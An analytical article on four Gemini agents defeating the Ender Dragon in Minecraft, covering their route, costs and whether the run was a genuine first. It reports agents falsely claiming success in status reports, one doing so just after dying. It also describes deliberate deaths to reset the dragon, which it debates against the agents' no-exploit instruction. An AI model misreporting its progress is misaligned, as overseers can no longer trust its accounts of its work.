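Making a flint and steel takes one iron ingot and one piece of flint, which drops from only about one gravel block in ten. The team had a flint and steel at 1h04 and a portal 38 minutes later. Finding a fortress took another hour and a quarter. Mineflayer can access only the nearby area that the server has sent to the player, so the agents could not look up a distant fortress and had to explore the Nether to find one.

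The Gemini agents got ender pearls nine minutes after the fortress. An Enderman has twice a player's health, and the trained agents in the MineDojo experiments almost never beat one. The Gemini agents fought Endermen from shelters two blocks high, which have room for a player, at 1.8 blocks tall, but not for an Enderman, at 2.9. The player can provoke an Enderman by looking at it, wait for it to reach the shelter, and hit its legs from far enough inside that it cannot hit back.

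Human players have long used the same trick, so the agents may have learned it in training. It suited them well because they could not control a fight blow by blow. Inside a shelter, the program has little to react to and can keep hitting whatever comes within reach. The agents also had to win this fight many times, because an Enderman drops a pearl only about half the time. A team that relies on Endermen for twelve pearls should expect to kill about 24.

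The team got its first blaze rods at 4h17, 80 minutes after finding the fortress. A blaze drops a rod only half the time, so the six rods needed for twelve eyes take a dozen kills on average. Blazes fly and shoot fireballs from a distance, so a low roof gives much less protection against them.

### Six hours to bring the powder home

By this point the team had found both ingredients for the eyes of ender, which take only seconds to make and need no crafting table. The team did not make them until 10h43, because it needed about six hours to bring the blaze powder home.

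The hard part was surviving the return journey. A player who dies in the Nether respawns in the Overworld and has to walk back to the portal, cross the Nether again without armour or weapons, and reach the dropped items before they vanish. Any items that fell into lava are lost.

Over the whole run, each player on the team died about once every 11 minutes. If deaths came at random at that rate, the chance of surviving for t minutes would be e^(−t/10.8), which is about 40 per cent for a ten-minute journey and 16 per cent for a twenty-minute one. This estimate is rough because real deaths cluster in fights and dangerous places. A careful traveller could do better, and one who had to leave a fortress full of blazes could do worse. Still, at these odds, a trip that a good player makes in minutes could take this team hours.

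Having four players made some of these losses reversible. Before the team opened the portal to the End, twelve eyes of ender, enough to fill any End portal, ended up on the ground, and the agents picked them up before they vanished. This probably saved hours, since the team might otherwise have had to go back to the Nether for six more blaze rods.

A teammate helps here mainly by being nearby. The five-minute countdown runs only while a player is close enough to keep that part of the world active. If a lone player dies far from their bed, the countdown usually pauses until they return, but they still have to make the whole journey. A teammate who is already there keeps the countdown running but may be able to collect everything within seconds. To do that, the teammate must survive whatever killed the first player and find out in time that something valuable is on the ground.

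### Finding the stronghold

A thrown eye flies only about 12 blocks towards the stronghold, according to *Eye of Ender*. A player could follow it and keep throwing, but each throw has a one-in-five chance of breaking the eye. The agents instead triangulated the stronghold's position by calculating where the directions of two throws crossed.

Minecraft gives horizontal positions as two coordinates, x, which increases towards the east, and z, which increases towards the south. Each throw defines a ray with a starting point P and a direction d, where d is a vector of length one. A point on the first ray has the form P₁ + t·d₁, where t is its distance from the start, and a point on the second has the form P₂ + s·d₂. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

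t = ((P₂ − P₁) × d₂) / (d₁ × d₂)

where the product a × b stands for aₓb_z − a_zbₓ.

The first ray in the run started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.3237, −0.9461), which is about 19 degrees east of north. The agents' code placed the crossing at (432, −1376). This point should lie on the first ray, and a check on each coordinate confirms that it does:

- x: (432 − 17.5) / 0.3237 ≈ 1,280.5
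- z: (−1376 + 164.5) / −0.9461 ≈ 1,280.5

Both coordinates give the same distance, so the crossing is about 1,280 blocks from where the player threw the first eye.

At that distance, a small error in either direction can move the crossing by many blocks. The denominator d₁ × d₂ equals, up to sign, the sine of the angle between the two rays, so the formula divides by a number close to zero when the rays are nearly parallel. If a player walks 200 blocks sideways before throwing the second eye, the two directions differ by about 9 degrees, and an error of a tenth of a degree in one of them moves the crossing by about 14 blocks. Human players usually estimate the direction by pointing the crosshair at the eye. A program can read the eye's coordinates as it flies, which is much more precise.

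The portal room was 43 blocks from the computed crossing, probably because eyes of ender point to the corner of a chunk rather than to the room itself. Chunks are the columns, 16 blocks wide and 16 blocks long, into which Minecraft divides its worlds. The computed point is (27 × 16, −86 × 16), exactly on a chunk corner. Only one in 256 pairs of whole-number coordinates is, so a measurement error is unlikely to have landed there by chance.

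Eyes of ender fly toward such a corner. Mojang's bug tracker entry *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner* describes the behaviour and lists 1.20.4, the version the agents played, as affected. That chunk contains the stronghold's entrance staircase, a few blocks in from the corner, but the portal room can be some way off. An older entry, *Eye of Ender (and /locate Stronghold) not centered on stronghold portal anymore*, records that eyes stopped flying to the portal itself in version 1.9, which Mojang marked as intended. The agents' code therefore seems to have found the eyes' target almost exactly, and the 43 blocks are the distance from that target to the portal room.

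The eyes also did not show how deep the stronghold was, because since version 1.19 they have always aimed at height 0, according to a third entry from Mojang. This portal room was at height −30, roughly 90 blocks below sea level. A program could detect the portal's frame through the rock, but an agent searching from the computed point would have had to extend Mineflayer's default search radius.

Walking 1,280 blocks takes about five minutes, so distance explains very little of the two and a half hours between making the eyes and finding the stronghold. The agents also had to throw the eyes, travel and dig while dying at their usual rate, and the loss and recovery of the twelve eyes probably happened during this time too. They entered the End 16 minutes after finding the stronghold.

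### Nearly fourteen hours in the End

The team spent 13 hours and 41 minutes fighting the dragon, half of the run. The last crystal was gone after 13 hours and one minute, and the dragon survived another 40 minutes.

The crystals were a particular problem for agents that play in bursts. The dragon has 200 points of health, and a crystal within range restores one point every half second. A badly wounded dragon can therefore recover completely in 100 seconds. Each Gemini agent started a new program every 141 seconds on average, so an agent that wounded the dragon with one program could find it fully healed when the next began. Only one crystal heals the dragon at a time, so destroying nine of the ten does not slow the healing while the dragon is near the last one.

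People usually shoot the crystals with a bow, but the tallest obsidian pillars rise about 40 blocks above the ground, and the agents had no ready-made code for aiming. They succeeded by climbing, repeatedly jumping and placing a block of dirt underfoot until they could reach a crystal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes the fight as "solved by stacking dirt", which fits the timeline, since the dragon died soon after the last crystal.

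VPT's policy could already climb this way in 2022, and the pathfinding plugin can too. The hard part was climbing in the End, where the dragon can knock a player off. An unprotected player at full health dies from a fall of 23 blocks. The dragon also destroys any dirt it flies through, but not obsidian. A crystal explodes when a player hits it, which can kill a player who has reached the top.

Dying in the End also took a long time to recover from. The player had to travel from their bed to the stronghold, go down to the portal and walk in from the arrival platform, about 100 blocks from the centre of the main island. Items that fell into the void were gone for good. The island is also full of Endermen, and a program that turns the player's head to aim at something can provoke one by accident.

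But a destroyed crystal stays destroyed, so a player could climb a pillar, break the crystal and die, and the team would still be closer to winning. A team that died every few minutes could therefore make steady progress, whereas on the journey home with the blaze powder, a death could undo everything since the last safe point. Attacking the dragon directly would not have allowed the same progress, because the remaining crystals would have restored its health between attempts.

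At one point the dragon got stuck, and the agents reset it by dying on purpose, since death was their only way out of the End. The reset probably worked because the game stops running the End when no players are there and reloads the dragon when one returns. If so, one agent could not have reset the dragon while its teammates stayed in the End.

The deaths seem closer to a repair than to a violation of the agents' instructions not to exploit flaws in the game, though this is debatable. They got the dragon moving again but did it no damage, and the players still had to come back and win the fight. A human player with a stuck dragon might well do the same.

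With all ten crystals gone, damage to the dragon also became permanent. A fully charged blow to the head with a diamond sword does seven points of damage, so about 29 of them would kill it. Hits elsewhere on its body do much less. The team needed 40 minutes because the dragon spends much of the fight in the air, out of a sword's reach, and they still had to get close to it to land a blow.

### How the agents worked together

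The agents, named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame, divided the work themselves. Their totals show how evenly they split the programming.

| Agent | Programs written | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| janesick | 646 | 50 |
| gyldenia | 727 | 79 |
| auratian | 735 | 53 |
| bulicame | 675 | 47 |
| Total | 2,783 | 229 |

The busiest agent wrote only 14 per cent more programs than the least busy, so none of them sat idle or only gave orders. Gyldenia sent about a third of the messages and may have coordinated more than the others, but it also wrote the second-most programs.

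The agents talked very little, sending about one message for every twelve programs, or roughly two per agent per hour. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sent about 5,900 messages in three hours of Minecraft, or 39 per agent per hour. Those agents had the goal of building a thriving civilisation, and they set up a ration ledger, permits and appointed operators, which takes much more discussion than killing a dragon. The Gemini agents also had a shared memory, so the number of messages understates how much information they exchanged.

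Talking less may have been an advantage, since *Collaborating Action by Action* found that communication was the main bottleneck. The game continues while an agent writes or reads a message, and its player may be exposed to attack during that time.

The team also built up 42 helper functions, which an agent could call instead of rewriting the same code. In the OpenKAGE experiments, each agent could call about 132 skills after some ten hours of play. The two counts are only loosely comparable, because OpenKAGE's software prompted its agents to save programs, while the Gemini agents decided for themselves what to keep. Reusable functions also tend to replace several narrower programs, so a smaller number does not necessarily mean the agents learned less.

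The agents shared warnings as well as code. If one agent dies and learns what to avoid, its warning can keep three others from dying the same way.

Shared information can also spread mistakes. Agents twice gave false reports that the team later corrected. Two in 27 hours is very few, but there may have been others, since an error that no agent noticed, or that made no difference to the game, would be much harder to find in the logs.

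DeepMind did not report a single-agent run for comparison, so how much the teamwork contributed is uncertain. Much of the route has to be done in order, so four players cannot finish it four times as fast. But they can gather materials in parallel, recover one another's items, and keep attacking the crystals while one of them walks back after dying. The Claude Opus 5 agent needed no teammates, but its ready-made tools spared it much of the programming that the Gemini agents had to do.

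### Deaths, errors and cost

The players died 605 times, about 151 times each. The dragon caused 69 of these deaths, or about one in nine, killing a player every 12 minutes on average during the fight.

OpenKAGE's agents died 16 times each in about ten hours on Hard. The Gemini players died more than three times as often per hour, even though they played on Easy. But OpenKAGE's agents rarely got beyond the Overworld, while the Gemini team spent half its time in the End and made repeated trips through the Nether. In the OpenKAGE tests, Voyager died about four times as often per hour as the Gemini players without leaving the Overworld.

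A human player who died every 11 minutes would probably give up or change their approach. The agents lost time and possessions when they died but carried on, and this persistence clearly helped them win. The number of deaths also shows that they never became good at staying alive, even though they could record lessons and warn one another. However, some of the 605 deaths were deliberate, so the total slightly overstates how often they failed to survive.

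About 610 programs, or 22 per cent, ended in an error, but these errors set the agent back much less than the deaths did. An error message usually gives the agent some idea of what to fix, and the next version may be running a minute or two later. An error could still be fatal if it left the player next to a monster.

The agents read 1.35 billion input tokens in total, or about 485,000 per program. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and input tokens are those the model receives rather than writes. The count is far larger than the programs and their results could account for because a language model has to receive its working history again each time it continues, so the same instructions, notes and earlier results are counted many times.

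The tokens cost about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard list prices. That is 19 or 37 cents per program, and roughly $5 or $10 for each hour that one agent played. These figures exclude what Google spent on training the model, whereas training accounts for most of the cost of an agent like VPT.

An average win could also cost more than this run did. Faldor and colleagues report that this was their first launch, so they did not pick it from a series of failures, but one success is weak evidence of how often the team would win. If it won half the time, a win would take two attempts on average and cost about $1,040 at the introductory prices, assuming that a failed attempt used as many tokens as this one.

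## Whether it was the first end-to-end completion

Faldor and colleagues write that their run was, to their knowledge, the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". In the same sentence, they add that nobody had scouted the seed in advance and that the team had "only the standard Mineflayer library" and no "other game-specific tools written by humans". Whether the claim holds depends on whether "first" means the first autonomous completion of any kind or only the first under these conditions.

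On a broad reading, no AI agent had completed the game before, and the second half only describes how the Gemini team did it. On a narrow reading, the second half is part of the claim, so other AI agents may have finished the game, but none with so little help made for Minecraft. The grammar slightly favours the broad reading, since a comma separates "first" from the conditions.

The rest of the paper fits only the narrow reading. Faldor and colleagues describe the Claude Opus 5 project and Malde's project as reporting "end-to-end dragon kills", and write that DeepMind's setting "differs mainly in what the agents were given". They do not argue that their run came earlier, that the two reports are wrong, or that a person helped the other agents. If any of those kills was autonomous, the broad reading is false and the narrow one could still be true, but only if DeepMind's run meets every condition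 in the sentence.

### Completion

Before the run, DeepMind set defeating the dragon as the agents' objective. Their instructions added, "This is the only criterion." The server log records that bulicame earned "Free the End", the advancement for killing the dragon. An advancement is an award that the game announces to everyone on the server. Most players count killing the dragon as completing the game.

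Speedrunners use a stricter standard, stopping the clock only when the player enters the exit portal that opens after the dragon dies. Entering it starts the credits. Faldor and colleagues do not report whether any agent did so. The team stayed active for about a day after the win, so it had time to enter the portal, but it was not instructed to.

The stricter definition would make the task little harder. The portal opens in the middle of the island where the fight takes place, and it stays open. Bulicame had only 2.5 of its 20 health points left and could easily have died on the way, but its death would not have brought the dragon back. Accounts of the three earlier kills also do not mention the portal, so the stricter definition cannot be used to determine which of the four came first.

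### End-to-end, with six restarts

In an end-to-end completion, the player starts empty-handed in a fresh world, and nobody skips a stage or supplies its result. The Gemini team went through all thirteen steps, but the world server restarted six times during the run. After a failure, the server loads its latest save, which may be up to five minutes old, and everything since then is lost.

A player who could reload at will could undo every death and retry carrying the blaze powder home, which took this team six hours, until it worked. Speedrunners would not accept such a run, and it would be hard to call it an ordinary game of survival.

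The six reloads fall far short of this. They undid at most 30 minutes of play, less than 2 per cent of the run. A team member died about once every 2.7 minutes, so if the server failed at random moments between saves, the reloads would have undone about five or six of the 605 deaths. They also undid any progress made in those minutes.

A single well-timed reload could still have mattered, for instance by restoring lost eyes of ender, but the team recovered its twelve eyes without one. When auratian drowned while carrying all of them, two teammates told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would vanish, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

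The restarts also paused the world for about 20 minutes in total, which may have given the agents time to think in safety. The official time of 27 hours and 14 minutes includes these pauses.

The agents could not restart the server on purpose, since their in-game programs could not start processes or write files, and this makes the restarts less worrying. Faldor and colleagues list the restarts among the limitations of their infrastructure. Most people would give a player credit for finishing the game even if the computer had crashed six times, and the same standard seems fair here.

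### Autonomous

An agent plays autonomously if no person chooses or corrects its actions after the start. People may still set the goal and prepare the game. For example, someone had to type a command to start AltoClef, and DeepMind's researchers set the number of players at four.

The Gemini run meets this definition even though the researchers could have paused or stopped it. Being able to intervene affects autonomy only if someone does, and they report no human input. The Observer, the fifth agent, was allowed to step in if the environment failed, such as when a tool broke or the agents reached a usage quota. It was told not to interfere with the players' strategy, and it never joined the game.

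The condition excludes a kill by Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams on Twitch. GameSpot's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* describes a seven-hour stream that ended with the dragon's defeat. This was run number 87, played in Hardcore mode, where a player who dies cannot come back. Human streamers played alongside Neuro-sama, and one of them, Crelly, spent most of the late game distracting it and saving it from death.

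Those rescues may well have decided the outcome, since one death ends the attempt in that mode. Neuro-sama took part in a completion, but not an autonomous one. The Gemini players also depended on rescues, such as the recovery of the twelve eyes, but the rescuer was always another agent under test.

It is less clear whether the two community kills of 2026 were autonomous. Faldor and colleagues call both kills end-to-end but do not say whether a person gave the agents any input during play. But they do not use this uncertainty to defend their own claim.

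### Whether a scripted bot is an AI agent

*altoclef*, the project's introduction, claims almost the same first for AltoClef's kill in May 2021. If AltoClef is an AI agent, the broad reading was false before language models could play the game.

There is a good case that AltoClef counts as AI. It combines search with hand-written rules, which AI researchers mainly worked on for much of the field's history. The Gemini agents' pathfinding plugin uses the same search method as AltoClef, A\*.

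The opposing argument is that "AI agent" now usually means a program that runs on a trained model. This definition handles borderline cases badly. If AltoClef's programmers had added a neural network just for chopping trees, as one 2021 MineRL team did, AltoClef would count as an AI agent, even though its decisions about how to win would be the same.

A better test is whether the agent or its programmers worked out what to do. AltoClef's programmers set the order of the steps, and its responses to danger, before the game began. The Gemini agents worked these out while playing, though they drew on what the model had learned from text about Minecraft. AltoClef therefore played autonomously but, unlike DeepMind's agents, did not have to work out how to finish the game.

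Researchers seem to have seen it similarly, or had not heard of AltoClef. The scripted kill was almost four years old when Scientific American reported Clune's view that the dragon was an even bigger target for AI.

The narrow reading's condition on tools would exclude AltoClef even if everyone agreed that it was AI, because AltoClef is itself a game-specific tool written by humans.

### Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin

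The condition on tools is the hardest to state precisely because the Gemini agents had Mineflayer, a human-written tool with no use outside Minecraft. The claim's wording implies as much, since "other game-specific tools" makes sense only if Mineflayer is one too.

The pathfinding plugin is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it is a separate package that a programmer has to install and load. The claim mentions only "the standard Mineflayer library", but the body of the paper says that the agents had the library "with its pathfinding plugin". Read literally, the claim is therefore wrong about the tools, because the plugin was a second one. The plugin also digs and builds its way along a route, which is specific to Minecraft.

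Publication alone is a poor standard for judging which tools are acceptable. DeepMind could defend the plugin by saying that it comes from the same developers as Mineflayer, that many Mineflayer programs use it, and that nobody wrote it for this run. Faldor and colleagues stress that the agents received the library "as published". But the plugins for fighting and collecting blocks are public too, and so is AltoClef. An agent whose only action was to start AltoClef would be using a published tool, and would deserve no credit for the kill.

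These tools differ in how much of the game they handle for the agent. The pathfinding plugin works out how to reach a place the agent has chosen. The agent must still work out that it needs blaze rods, where to look for a fortress and how to survive there. A fighting plugin would handle part of the combat, and AltoClef handles everything. The pathfinding plugin is near the low end of this scale, but above a function that digs one block.

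The agents' command-line client carried programs and results but added no helper functions, so it did none of the playing.

The word "humans" in the claim also matters, because the agents built their own tools for Minecraft during the run. After 19 minutes, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting. All four agents later used a helper function with the fix, which appeared in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total. Another helper, which made leftover code from a timed-out program stop itself, appeared in 1,519 programs, more than half. Other helpers kept a player afloat in water or counted items. These tools are part of the achievement because the agents found the problems and wrote the solutions themselves.

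Tools that a language model writes before the run are a harder case. Suppose a developer asked Claude to write a set of high-level tools, tested them in the game and asked for corrections until they worked. The tools would not be "written by humans", but they would give the playing agent the same advantage as if a person had written them. The condition would be clearer if it limited the tools the agent has when the game begins, regardless of who or what wrote them.

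So the run does not meet the condition as worded, but it meets a slightly weaker one, that the agents started with no human-written Minecraft tools except an interface to the game and a route planner.

### An unknown map

The last condition is that nobody had scouted the world. DeepMind generated it at random, and the agents had to search for the fortress and the stronghold.

Even with random seeds, a team could gain an advantage by launching fifty runs and reporting only the one where everything the players needed happened to be close together. This would help about as much as scouting a world in advance. The Gemini team had some luck, because auratian found 55 blocks of lava in a village near the starting point, which made the Nether portal easier to build.

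DeepMind says this was the first launch it tried, so it did not choose the world for being convenient. The stronghold was also 1.3 kilometres from that village, and a world chosen to make the task easier would probably have had one closer.

### The four kills side by side

The table compares the four kills on each of the claim's conditions and on difficulty, which is not part of the claim. "Not given" means the point cannot be determined from the available accounts.

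| | AltoClef | Claude Opus 5 agent | Malde's agent | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon killed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exit portal entered | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| End-to-end | Yes, by its makers' account | Yes, by DeepMind's account | Doubtful, since Peaceful has no blazes | Yes, with six restarts |
| Human input during play | None, by its makers' account | Not given | Not given | None |
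| What chose the actions | Hand-written rules | A language model | A planner and an action-selection model | A language model for each of four players |
| Human-written tools for the game | The whole strategy | 37 high-level tools | Not given | Mineflayer and a pathfinding plugin |
| Seed | Not given | Not given | Fixed speedrun seed | Random |
| Difficulty | Not given | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |

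None of the three earlier kills meets all of the claim's conditions. AltoClef and the Claude agent had far more human-written help, and Malde's agent played on a seed that speedrunners already knew. None of them therefore disproves the narrow claim, provided that the pathfinding plugin counts as part of the standard equipment.

The Claude agent's kill on 15 September disproves the broad claim unless a person intervened in that run, and nobody has suggested that one did. In *Gemini 4 logra lo imposible y termina 'Minecraft' sin ayuda humana*, a report for the Spanish-language technology site Hipertextual, Miranda (2026) attributes a slightly different claim to the researchers, that a *group* of AI agents had completed the game for the first time. This claim may well be true, because AltoClef and the Claude agent each played alone. But it is a less impressive first, since teammates can make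 the game easier.

### Can enough conditions make anything a first?

A sceptic could object that almost any result is a first if described in enough detail. The Gemini run was presumably also the first completion of version 1.20.4 by four players who sent exactly 229 messages, but that first would not matter. AI Bengineering could also claim a first, for a single language-model agent on Normal difficulty.

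The natural reply is that DeepMind's conditions are not arbitrary, because they track how much help people gave the agents, which readers need to know to judge what the agents did. A scouted seed gives an agent knowledge it would otherwise have to gather, and a high-level tool gives it a skill it would otherwise have to develop. A version number, by contrast, doesn't show who did the work.

DeepMind did not invent all of these conditions to suit its result. In 2022, MineDojo's "Playthrough" task already called for a barehanded start in a new world. *MineNPC-Task* also forbids agents from inspecting the seed.

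This reply justifies the conditions that DeepMind included, but not its omission of difficulty and the number of players, which also affect how much an agent has to do. The Claude agent had the harder task on both counts because it played alone and on Normal difficulty, but the Gemini agents had less ready-made help. Neither kill was harder in every respect, so ranking them would require weighing ready-made tools against difficulty.

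Faldor and colleagues cite both community projects, give the Claude agent's difficulty as Normal and list their own Easy setting as a limitation. They do not cite AltoClef, although a search for bots that had beaten Minecraft could have found it. Citing it would have done little to weaken their claim, because the condition on tools excludes it, and would have shown readers why the claim needs that condition and the words "AI agents".

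The omission also shows that a claim qualified by "to our knowledge" can overlook relevant work. Much of the work on Minecraft bots comes from hobbyists, who post code and videos instead of papers. An earlier completion that met all of DeepMind's conditions could be in a repository that few people have seen.

### What outsiders can check

DeepMind has strong evidence of the kill but has not released most of it. The agents' own reports would not be enough. One of auratian's programs reported a success that had not happened, and one second after burning to death, janesick reported coming back with twelve blaze powder. The server log is more reliable because the game writes it, regardless of what the agents believe.

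Two other records support the log entry for "Free the End". The players' programs read the dragon's health as it fell during the final fight, and the saved world contains a dragon egg on top of the exit portal, where the game places one after the first dragon dies. The log entry is not conclusive by itself because an administrator can award an advancement with a command, but cheat commands were disabled and none of the agents' programs used a server command.

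The paper includes excerpts from DeepMind's records, including part of the program that located the stronghold, but does not link to a public copy of the full records. Releasing the seed alone would let anyone generate the same map and check that the portal room is at the coordinates given in the paper. The full log would also show when the six restarts happened and what the team lost or regained each time.

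Outsiders have different evidence for the other kills:

- AltoClef's makers published its code and a video. Anyone can install the bot and see whether it still wins, although the version its introduction describes is for Minecraft 1.18. The video shows one kill, while the code allows as many tests as one likes.
- AI Bengineering published its code and a dataset. These should let a reader see what the 37 tools do, which is the main thing missing from DeepMind's one-sentence description. Repeating the run would also take access to Claude Opus 5.
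- Malde published code. It could show how the agent finished on Peaceful without blazes, and whether its maker gave it a route.

All three projects are more open than DeepMind's in that other people can inspect the software that played. DeepMind's paper describes its run in much more detail than the public descriptions of the other projects do, including times, causes of death and costs.

The best check on DeepMind's result would be for another team to repeat it with the same model and a comparable coding harness. The attempt might fail, since GPT-6 Astra reached only 16 of 24 milestones in the test by Su and colleagues. A few repeat runs would add little evidence about who was first, but they would show whether the Gemini team's win was typical.

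### How the conditions fared in the headlines

News reports on 19 and 20 October varied in how many of the result's qualifications they included. Engadget's headline, *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026), does not claim a first, and "no human intervention" accurately describes the run.

HotHardware's headline includes the phrase "No Human Help", which is a stronger claim. Nobody helped during the game, but people had written the library and the plugin that every program relied on. In the article, *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, Leong (2026) writes that the agents had no "game-specific modifications". This is defensible if it means that DeepMind did not modify the game, since Mineflayer connects from outside as a player would, but readers could easily take it to mean that the agents had no software made for Minecraft.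 Leong does mention an "open-source interface library", but also credits the agents with "multimodal reasoning", which usually means reasoning about images or sound as well as text, although the agents played entirely through text.

The problem with the tools condition is especially clear in Miranda's article, which says that the agents received no special tools created for Minecraft, then explains in the next sentence that each one controlled its player through Mineflayer. The headline says that Gemini achieved "the impossible", although DeepMind's paper cites two earlier kills.

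Tom's Hardware was more careful. Its headline attributes the result to DeepMind with the word "says" and mentions the 605 deaths and the Easy difficulty.

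## How much the interface, the difficulty and prior knowledge helped

Most headlines left out how much easier the set-up made the game. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could read information human players cannot see, that they played on Easy, and that the model already knew a great deal about Minecraft. We cannot tell from DeepMind's single run how much each advantage helped, but other teams' experiments give some idea.

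### Playing from the screen

A comparable model's progress without Mineflayer gives some idea of how much Mineflayer helped. In a 141-hour test in September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft by looking at the screen and sending keyboard and mouse input. Astra gathered six blaze rods, enough for twelve eyes of ender, but only three ender pearls, enough for three.

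According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra put its valuable late-game items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that walks up to players and explodes, then destroyed the chest and Astra's bed. Astra discovered the loss only later, and spent several hours farming potatoes. Vals AI wrote that it "all went downhill from here". Tom's Hardware calls the model sad and defeated, but a player who has lost everything needs food, so the farming may have begun as a sensible first step.

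The Gemini team had its first pearls and blaze rods after a little over four hours. Astra played for 141 hours, more than the four Gemini players' combined total of about 109. The difference can't be put down to the interface alone, because the two runs used different models, Astra had no teammates, and the difficulty settings and harnesses weren't matched. Luck also played a part, since a creeper could just as easily have destroyed the shared chest where the Gemini team kept 15 pearls.

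A closer comparison uses the same model with different interfaces. Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon with 37 high-level tools. Su and colleagues gave the same model first-person images and some text, such as its coordinates, and tested it on the route to the dragon. It completed 6 of 24 milestones on average, or 10.3 with their memory system. GPT-6 Astra reached 16 with that memory system, but the milestones after that include killing a blaze and an Enderman.

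The conditions were also harsher in other ways. Each attempt lasted at most 36,000 steps, which is half an hour if a step is one of Minecraft's 20 updates a second. Whenever the agent died, it lost its possessions and everything it had built or dug. The low scores therefore can't be attributed to the images alone, though they suggest that the tools were a large part of why Claude won.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent that receives video and returns key presses and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal data. The team trained a small Gemini model further on recordings of people playing other 3D games. They then tested the agent on 50 Minecraft tasks from MineDojo, covering combat, gathering and tool-making, with 15 starting situations for each. They kept Minecraft out of both the recordings and the reinforcement learning, so the test measured how well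 SIMA 2 could transfer its skills to a new game. For comparison, they recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft.

The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 generalises well to games it has not trained on. In the games it did train on, it roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human players. It had the most room for improvement in combat and gathering resources, and reaching and killing the dragon depends heavily on both. The Minecraft tasks were also short and separate, so doing well on them would not show that SIMA 2 could finish the game. Faldor and colleagues cite SIMA 2 when they write that playing from pixels "remains much harder" than playing through Mineflayer.

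### Blocks behind rock

Because Mineflayer reports blocks hidden behind rock, an agent can appear to have found a diamond when the library did the searching.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, measured what this hidden information is worth. They built software that controls what the agent and its tools can know about the world, and compared two conditions:

- In the sight-only condition, the software traces lines outwards from the player's eyes in every direction and records the first surface each line meets, up to 64 blocks away. It also records any block the player touches. The agent loses a record after 20 seconds without seeing the block again.
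- In the full-access condition, the agent and its tools can read every block and creature in the area around the player that the server has loaded, as they could with Mineflayer.

Both conditions used the same model, tools and worlds. The sight-only condition is still generous, since the agent can see behind itself and in the dark, and never mistakes one block for another.

Six language models played in ten worlds, five times per world in each condition. They started with nothing, had an hour of game time, and were asked to get as far as they could towards opening the portal to the End. They played on Easy and respawned after dying, as the Gemini agents did, but the game paused between actions, so unlike those agents they had no limit on their thinking time.

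Three mid-sized models found diamonds in 32 to 40 per cent of sight-only runs and 76 to 94 per cent of full-access runs. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, found them in 72 per cent of sight-only runs, less often than any of the mid-sized models did with full access. Kimi reached the Nether in 52 per cent of full-access runs but never in sight-only runs.

Extra time did not make up for the missing information. With two hours instead of one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found diamonds in 46 per cent of sight-only runs, up from 32 per cent, but it still never entered the Nether. When Yi and colleagues let it see through rock and changed nothing else, that closed 93 per cent of the score gap between the two conditions, and 96 per cent for another model.

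They also restricted only what the model itself could read, while its tools kept full access. The same two models recovered 70 and 98 per cent of the difference. Telling the Gemini agents not to look for hidden blocks would therefore not have removed their advantage, because their library and pathfinding plugin would still have used the information.

To find out where the information mattered most, Yi and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on separate stages of the route, 30 times per condition. They gave the agent the equipment for each stage and ended an attempt at the first death. The table leaves out the first four stages, which involve only wood and stone. The agent always completed those. Attempts that neither succeeded nor ended in death ran out of time.

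| Stage | Sight only: succeeded | Sight only: died | Full access: succeeded | Full access: died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 15 | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | 11 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Collect ten obsidian | 8 | 3 | 19 | 8 |
| Build a portal and enter the Nether | 28 | 2 | 29 | 1 |
| Find a fortress | 7 | 19 | 23 | 7 |
| Get blaze powder | 2 | 28 | 7 | 23 |
| Find and open the End portal | 0 | 1 | 23 | 6 |

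The difference was largest for the End portal. The agent started with 24 ender pearls and 24 blaze powder, twice the most the portal could require, and had 20 minutes of game time. It succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts with full access but never in the sight-only condition, where it nearly always failed because time ran out.

Full access helped much less with blaze powder. The agent started this stage with a sword, a bow and some armour, already inside a fortress, so it had little searching to do. It found the blazes sooner with full access, but the main obstacle was now fighting rather than searching, and it died in every failed attempt.

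Information made almost no difference to building the Nether portal, but how the agent acted on the world may have mattered. Su and colleagues gave a similar task to an agent that worked from first-person images, with the materials supplied and a limit of 6,000 steps. It finished the portal with only one of the three memory systems they compared. EviCraft's agent had the same number of game updates and almost always succeeded. It could place a block at exact coordinates, whereas an agent working from images has to judge from each view whether the frame is taking the right shape.

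The Gemini run fits this pattern. The team found diamonds, a fortress and the stronghold in a few hours each, and spent most of its time bringing the blaze powder home and fighting in the End. Hidden information probably saved the team a lot of searching, especially around the stronghold, where a program could detect the portal's frame through the rock. This information explains much less of the team's success in the two longest stages.

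EviCraft may still exaggerate how much the Gemini agents depended on seeing through rock, because they had more than a day to search and Argon may be better at searching than the models Yi and colleagues tested. Thirty volunteers who used the same tools and sight-only information made a diamond pickaxe in 22 of 30 attempts, twice as often as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so searching by sight is possible.

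The Gemini agents could also read the dragon's internal state, including a number for what it was doing. They used this number to write a rule that players should approach only while the dragon is perched. Human players can see when the dragon is perched, so here the hidden data mostly made up for the agents' inability to see.

### Easy difficulty and free respawns

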